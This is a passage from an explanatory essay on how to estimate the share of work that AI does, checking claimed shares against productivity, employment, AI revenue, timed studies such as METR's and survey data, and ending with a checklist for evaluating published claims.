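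When a mechanic asks an AI system for help with a car, the chat records include the advice but not the repair work. If a job takes 45 minutes to diagnose and 135 minutes to fix, and AI cuts the diagnosis to 15 minutes, it saves 30 of 180 minutes, or 17%. A researcher who credits AI with all 180 minutes overstates its contribution sixfold. The customer who brings in the car usually sets the goal.

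AI use is also concentrated in well-paid work. In Google's data, an occupation with 1% higher median earnings has over 2.5% more AI use. Counting all conversations equally therefore already gives well-paid occupations more weight, and multiplying by wages gives them still more. Estimating hours for each occupation before applying wages corrects this.

Most conversations with AI are not part of paid work. Over 86% of the conversational use in Google's data is private, and much of it concerns household management, purchases and repairs. Questions about government services are almost twenty times as common as one would expect from the time people spend on those services.

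Time-use accounts put a value on unpaid work in three steps:

1. Use diaries to find out how long people spend on each activity.
2. Keep the activities that someone could have paid another person to do. Cooking passes this test, but watching a film doesn't.
3. Multiply the hours by a wage. The *replacement cost* is what it would cost to hire someone, and the *opportunity cost* is what the person could have earned in the same time.

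Iscenko and colleagues estimate that if AI saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week at home, the gain would be worth about $100 billion. They assumed the 30 minutes rather than measuring it. Across roughly 270 million adults, that saving comes to 7 billion hours a year, so the estimate implies a value of about $14 an hour. At an opportunity cost of $35 an hour, the same time would be worth about $246 billion.

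Neither amount is AI's share of household work. If an adult does 20 hours of unpaid work a week with AI's help and would otherwise have needed 20.5, AI's net contribution is the half hour saved, or 2.4% of the 20.5 hours. This figure leaves out better results, such as when AI helps someone win an appeal against a parking fine but doesn't save them any time writing it.

None of this enters the production share, which counts only paid work, so private use could double without changing it.

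The table compares the kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Can people count the output? | Does anyone log AI's part? | Does pay reflect value? | Who sets the ends? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Yes, but lines and releases give very different shares | Often, with labels and tool records | Roughly, if the data include stock-based pay | Mostly managers and engineers |
| Trading and credit | Yes | Often, but together with fixed rules | Weakly, where bonuses depend on capital | Clients, fund managers and lenders |
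| Customer service | Yes, under a stated rule for "resolved" | Yes, in chat records | Depends on the country where staff work | The company |
| Public administration | Decisions can be counted more easily than correct decisions | Depends on the agency | Only by convention | Politicians and the officials who approve the rules |
| Health care | Yes, but patients and readings give different shares | In detail in trials | Imperfectly, where governments or insurers set fees | Patients, clinicians and those who fund care |
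| Physical trades | Yes, by the job | Only the advice | Roughly | Mostly customers |
| Unpaid household work | Only the hours, from diaries | Only the conversations | No pay, so statisticians borrow a wage | Mostly the household |

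## Checking a claimed share against outside evidence

If AI does a tenth of a country's work, other statistics should differ from what they would have been without it. Suppose people in a small economy used to work 100 hours a week, and AI now completes 10% of all the work, weighted by wages. At least one of these things must have happened:

- People work less. They put in 90 hours, and the economy produces as much as before.
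- People produce more. They still work 100 hours, which is now 90% of the total, so the economy gets 111 hours' worth of work.
- People fill the time with something else, such as checking the AI's output or doing work that statisticians don't count. Hours and measured output both stay the same.

| What happened | Where it would appear | Delay | Why it might not appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People work less | Hours and employment in the Current Population Survey | Weeks | Demand grew, or firms kept staff they no longer needed |
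| People produce more | Output per hour | About two months, then years of revisions | Price indexes missed the gain, or other steps held up production |
| Other work fills the time | AI questions in the Annual Business Survey | About two years | The survey doesn't ask about AI every year |

Even the statistics that come out quickly have gaps. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the Current Population Survey covers too few households to follow a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. A newer Census Bureau survey was due to ask firms what they spent on AI in 2025, but by mid-2026 the bureau had released only the survey's 2023 data.

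AI can also take time to raise productivity. Goldschlag cites research on manufacturers in which AI use first lowered labour productivity and later raised it. The lack of a productivity gain so far is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do, but better evidence against a claim that AI already saves a lot of labour.

If AI adds 11% to the work an economy gets done, output should rise by about 6%, assuming that the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same and that labour's share of income is 57%. Spread over three years, that adds about 2 percentage points to annual growth. US output per worker grew by an average of 1.22% a year from 2010 to 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), so a gain of that size would have more than doubled the growth rate.

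### Output and productivity in the United States

Output per worker grew by 2.17% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, about 0.95 points above that average. If AI caused all of the excess, the same arithmetic implies that it added about 1.7% to the work done that year. AI probably added much less. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff review published in November, concludes that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far.

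Their review does find large effects elsewhere. Investment in data centres has surged, and companies that produce AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. A boom in building and selling AI can raise GDP before customers get much work out of it, so GDP growth alone is poor evidence for a high production share.

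In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated in March 2026, aleximas interprets a large upward revision to the official data as a sign of AI's effect. One way to test this is to compare industries. If AI were behind the pickup, the gap in productivity growth between the industries most exposed to AI and the rest should have widened. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, group US industries by exposure and find that productivity does grow faster in the most exposed group, but that the trends in all the groups have stayed fairly consistent over time.

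The information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres, may be an exception. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.68% since 2010. The St. Louis Fed calls this a possible early sign of gains from AI. But the sector employs only 1.8% of workers, and some of the growth may come from selling computing power to AI companies rather than from using AI.

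The Swedish news article *AI ökar tempot* (Realtid) reports an estimate from Federal Reserve research that AI has so far contributed 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. In the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), workers' own estimates imply that AI saves 2.1% of task-hours, which would be worth about 1.2% of output. The two figures are compatible if AI has contributed 0.25 to 0.5 points a year for a few years. If that is the total contribution so far, workers are overstating the time they save or not turning all of it into output.

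### Young workers, programmers and tasks

Employment data could reveal savings that don't appear in productivity data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It follows a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

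The paper finds no widespread job losses. Employment in its sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The same gap was 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

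Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In any case, if young workers in exposed jobs earn 2% of all wages, closing a 19% gap would add less than 0.5% to the wage bill, which is small next to a claimed share of 10%.

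The same is true of programmers. The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* describes a study by Crane and Soto, who estimated how many programmers there would be if they had kept the same share of each industry's jobs. This avoids mistaking a slump in the technology industry for a shift away from programmers. They found a shortfall of about three percentage points a year, or roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. That is about 0.3% of US workers, and many of the would-be programmers probably found other work.

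Small changes in employment can still hide a lot of substitution. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied AI at US firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. It used résumés to find the employees who build AI applications, used language models to extract what those applications do, and matched the applications to tasks in O*NET. When a task's exposure rose by one standard deviation, the firm's demand for the related skills fell by 2% relative to other tasks.

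The effect on a job depended on how AI exposure was spread across its tasks. A customer service chatbot affects nearly all of an agent's tasks, while software that files expense reports affects one task and leaves the employee more time for the rest. Over five years, a one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's average exposure cut its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5%. A one-standard-deviation rise in the concentration of exposure in a few tasks raised that share by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining loss of employment.

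Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which each firm had traditionally recruited. If those universities began producing more AI graduates, adopting AI became cheaper for the firm for reasons largely unrelated to its own prospects. Their causal claim is therefore stronger than one based on exposure alone, though the effects may differ in size for generative AI.

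Employment can therefore stay stable while AI does a tenth of the work, as long as output rises. In the United States, employment and output have both changed far too little for a *net* share of 10%. This is much weaker evidence against a completion share of 10%, because people could spend most of the time saved checking the AI's work.

### Comparing the claim with AI companies' revenue

A claimed share can also be checked against what people pay for AI. US wages and salaries come to roughly $13 trillion a year, so 10% of the wage bill is $1.3 trillion. The reported annualized revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $135 billion (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*; Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and both figures are unaudited and extrapolate recent revenue to a full year.

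It is tempting to conclude that AI can't be doing $1.3 trillion of work if its two best-known developers take in a tenth of that. But this assumes a price. Let *R* be the revenue from paid work in the US, *W* the wage bill, and *k* the price of AI work as a fraction of what people would charge for the same work. Then

AI's work as a share of the wage bill = *R* ÷ (*k* × *W*)

If half of the $135 billion comes from paid work in the US, *R* is $67.5 billion:

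| Price of AI per dollar of human work (*k*) | Human work it replaces | Share of the wage bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.00 | $67.5 billion | 0.5% |
| 25 cents | $270 billion | 2.1% |
| 5 cents | $1.35 trillion | 10% |
| 1 cent | $6.75 trillion | 52% |

Revenue alone doesn't rule out any of these rows. But a share of 10% implies that firms pay about 5 cents for each dollar of work, and anyone who claims that share can be asked for evidence of that price. For the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, an accepted result would cost about $360 if every attempt used the full budget, while the average freelancer charged $633. At that price, 57 cents per dollar, the revenue would buy work worth only 0.9% of the wage bill. Other work may be much cheaper. For example, a chat that costs a few cents may produce a letter that would have taken a lawyer half an hour to draft.

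The figure of one half is also a guess. The revenue includes private subscriptions and foreign customers, but leaves out other developers, firms that run open models themselves, and free use. According to Coyle and Poquiz, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, and some of the people who paid nothing were surely using it for work.

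The comparison is most useful for checking whether several claims fit together. The survey estimate of 2.1% implies a price of about 25 cents per dollar of labour saved, which is plausible because firms would want to save much more than they spend. A company that claims a 10% share while charging half what people charge has probably made a mistake.

### When people misjudge the time they save

The survey estimate depends on people knowing how long their work would have taken without AI. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that were then among the best.

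The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39%.

METR's result is a poor guide to what AI does now. The tools it tested are more than a year old, and the developers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

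METR thinks these later figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for that reason. AI likely helps most on those tasks. Recruiting a fair comparison group gets harder as people rely more on AI, so researchers who want such measurements should make them soon.

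The gap between belief and measurement matters more for surveys than the slowdown does. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, a developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% thinks it would have taken 149 minutes. That is an overestimate of 49%. In the RPS, workers use AI for 6.3% of their hours and report saving about 20 minutes for each hour of use, so they think 100 assisted minutes would otherwise have taken 134. The table shows what happens if they overestimate that time:

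| Overestimate of the time needed without AI | Hours saved, as a share of all hours worked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 49%, as in METR's first trial | −0.6% |

Nobody knows which row is right for the whole workforce. An accountant who uses AI to write a formula may judge the time saved more accurately than a programmer who spends two hours with it on a difficult bug. But even a moderate error would remove most of the reported gain. Executives' reports have a similar weakness. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that measured productivity gains at US firms lag behind the gains executives perceive.

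To correct for respondents misjudging how much time AI saves them, researchers could pay a few hundred of them to do some of their ordinary tasks with AI and some without, in random order, and time both. They could then compare the measured savings with those people's survey answers and use the difference to adjust everyone else's. Surveying more people wouldn't remove the error, because a larger sample would only estimate the same mistake more precisely. The researchers would need a separate correction for each kind of work, and would have to repeat the measurements as the tools improve.

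### Why the published figures differ

The published figures range from about 2% to 78%, but they count different things:

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US labour time within AI's reach | 40.2% | 2026 | Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga |
| US labour income exposed to AI | 40% | 2025 | Arnon |
| Exposed share of the US economy, from the same ratings as Arnon's | 20% | 2024 | Acemoglu |
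| US wage value of skills that existing tools can perform | 11.7% | 2025 | Chopra and colleagues |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | Late 2025 | TechInformed |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 | TechInformed |
| US firms that use AI | 18% | End of 2025 | Allen |
| US working hours with generative AI in use | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog |
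| US task-hours that AI saves, from the RPS | 2.1% | Second quarter of 2026 | Calculated from Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| US working hours that AI saves, from the Census household survey | 2.0% | March 2026 | Calculated from the U.S. Census Bureau |
| New code at Google that AI generates | 75% | April 2026 | Pichai |
| Anthropic's research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Mint |

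Definitions explain most of the spread. In the RPS for the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers used generative AI in a given week, they used it for 6.3% of all hours, and it saved 2.1% of task-hours. The first figure is about nineteen times the last. Acemoglu and Arnon report exposure figures that differ by a factor of two, mostly because they scored the same ratings differently. Wording alone can have nearly as large an effect. Goldschlag attributes a jump from 10% to 17% in firms' reported AI use to the Census Bureau's new question.

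Disagreement over facts is easiest to see where two surveys count the same unit. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 69% of firms use AI, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The Census Bureau's figure is 18% of firms, so the two differ by a factor of almost four. Differences in the countries, the mix of firms and the meaning of "AI" explain some of the gap, but the respondents may also have different beliefs about what their staff do. For weekly use by workers, the surveys differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

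The two estimates of time saved agree almost perfectly, but both rely on workers' guesses about how long a week's work would have taken without AI. If people everywhere overestimate that time, the two surveys will agree and both be wrong. These two rows may therefore contain the largest factual uncertainty about the production share, even though they look the most consistent.

### Checks on the end-setting share

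There is no outside total against which to check the share of goals set by AI. Hours, output and revenue could all stay the same even if AI chose a tenth of an economy's goals. The available checks test whether the measurement is repeatable and whether the records are accurate.

In **repeat coding**, two people who don't work for the organisation classify the same decisions without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they each read the records of 100 decisions, and each concludes that AI proposed the adopted option in 10. If they agree on 90 of the 100 decisions, only 5 decisions are on both lists of 10. Their shares match and their overall agreement is high, but they disagree about 10 of the 15 decisions that at least one of them listed.

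Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance. Two raters who each picked 10 of the 100 decisions at random would agree on 82% of them on average, because both would leave out most of the same ones. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Anyone who publishes an end-setting share should publish kappa with it, and if kappa is low, they should rewrite the coding rules before collecting more data.

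**Audits of sampled decisions.** Raters can agree perfectly on a record that is false, so auditors also need to find out where the proposals came from. They can't trace every decision, but they can draw dollars at random from the organisation's budget and investigate the decision that governs each one. A decision that governs $2 million is then twenty times as likely to be selected as one that governs $100,000, so the results need no further weighting by dollar value.

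Suppose a large company's records attribute 30% of its spending to goals that AI proposed. Auditors sample 100 dollars at random from the other 70%, look at drafts and chat histories, and interview whoever wrote the proposals. They find that the idea came from a chatbot for 10 of those dollars. The corrected share is 30% + 70% × 10%, or 37%, with a range of roughly 34% to 42% from sampling error. The auditors should also check the first 30%, because staff may credit AI with an idea they had already suggested to it.

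**Removing the AI.** A trial without the AI can test whether it influenced which goals people chose, but it needs a comparison group because organisations change their goals anyway. If departments that lose the AI change 30% of their goals at the next planning round, and similar departments that keep it change 20%, the removal accounts for only 10 percentage points. The company should choose at random which departments lose the AI, since it may otherwise pick those whose managers were least attached to the AI's advice.

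### Interests and targets

AI developers have the best records of how people use their systems, but they also have an interest in the results. A high production share helps sell the product, and a low end-setting share reassures customers and regulators that people are in charge, so these incentives could bias the first figure upward and the second downward. But a developer that wants stricter regulation might gain from reporting high figures for both. A reader therefore can't correct for the conflict of interest by adjusting each figure by a fixed amount.

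Having an AI model do the rating doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the company still chooses the model, its instructions and the records it reads. It would be better to set the rating rules before collecting the data, then have outsiders rate a random sample without knowing the company's ratings. Running a competitor's model on the same sample would be cheaper, but two models can share a bias toward accepting confident output as correct.

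A measure also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to raise it. Suppose a team writes 600 lines of code by hand and AI writes 400, so AI's share is 40%. The company then announces a bonus for teams that reach 80%. If the AI uses 2,400 lines to do the same job, the team earns the bonus without giving the AI any more work. Similarly, an employee who knows the boss wants everyone to use AI may say in a survey that they use it every day, even if they don't.

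End-setting measures are at least as easy to manipulate. A company that promises to keep AI's share of final choices below 1% can add a button for a person to press after each AI decision. Its reported share falls even if nobody reads what they approve. Using a different measure for audits than for targets would help. For example, the target could cover final choices, while auditors test how often managers follow a recommendation after someone has swapped the order of its options.

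### A checklist for published claims

1. Find out what the percentage is a percentage *of*. If it counts workers, firms, chats or lines of code, it is not a share of work.
2. Check whether the total includes physical work, the self-employed and work that has left the payroll. A share of computer-based tasks will be much higher than a share of all work.
3. Decide whether the figure describes what AI could do, when people use it, what it completes, or what it saves after checking. Compare it only with figures of the same kind.
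4. Look for the weights, and check whether they count tasks, hours or pay.
5. Ask who estimated the time saved. Be cautious if it was the user or an AI model and nobody timed the same kind of work without AI.
6. Work out what the claim implies for hours and output. If neither has changed enough, ask where the saved time went.
7. Divide what people paid for the AI by the value of the human work it supposedly did. If the resulting price looks implausible, at least one of the two figures is wrong.
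8. Check the date, the models and the wording of the question.
9. Find out who produced the figure, what they gain from it, and whether anyone else could repeat the calculation. Ask if employees had a target for the same measure.
10. If the claim is about goals, find out which level of goals it covers, and whether AI proposed them, chose them or could act without anyone being able to overrule it. Ask how often a second rater agreed.
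11. Look for a range, and for the assumption that changes the result most. If the claim gives only a single number, try halving and doubling its least certain input.
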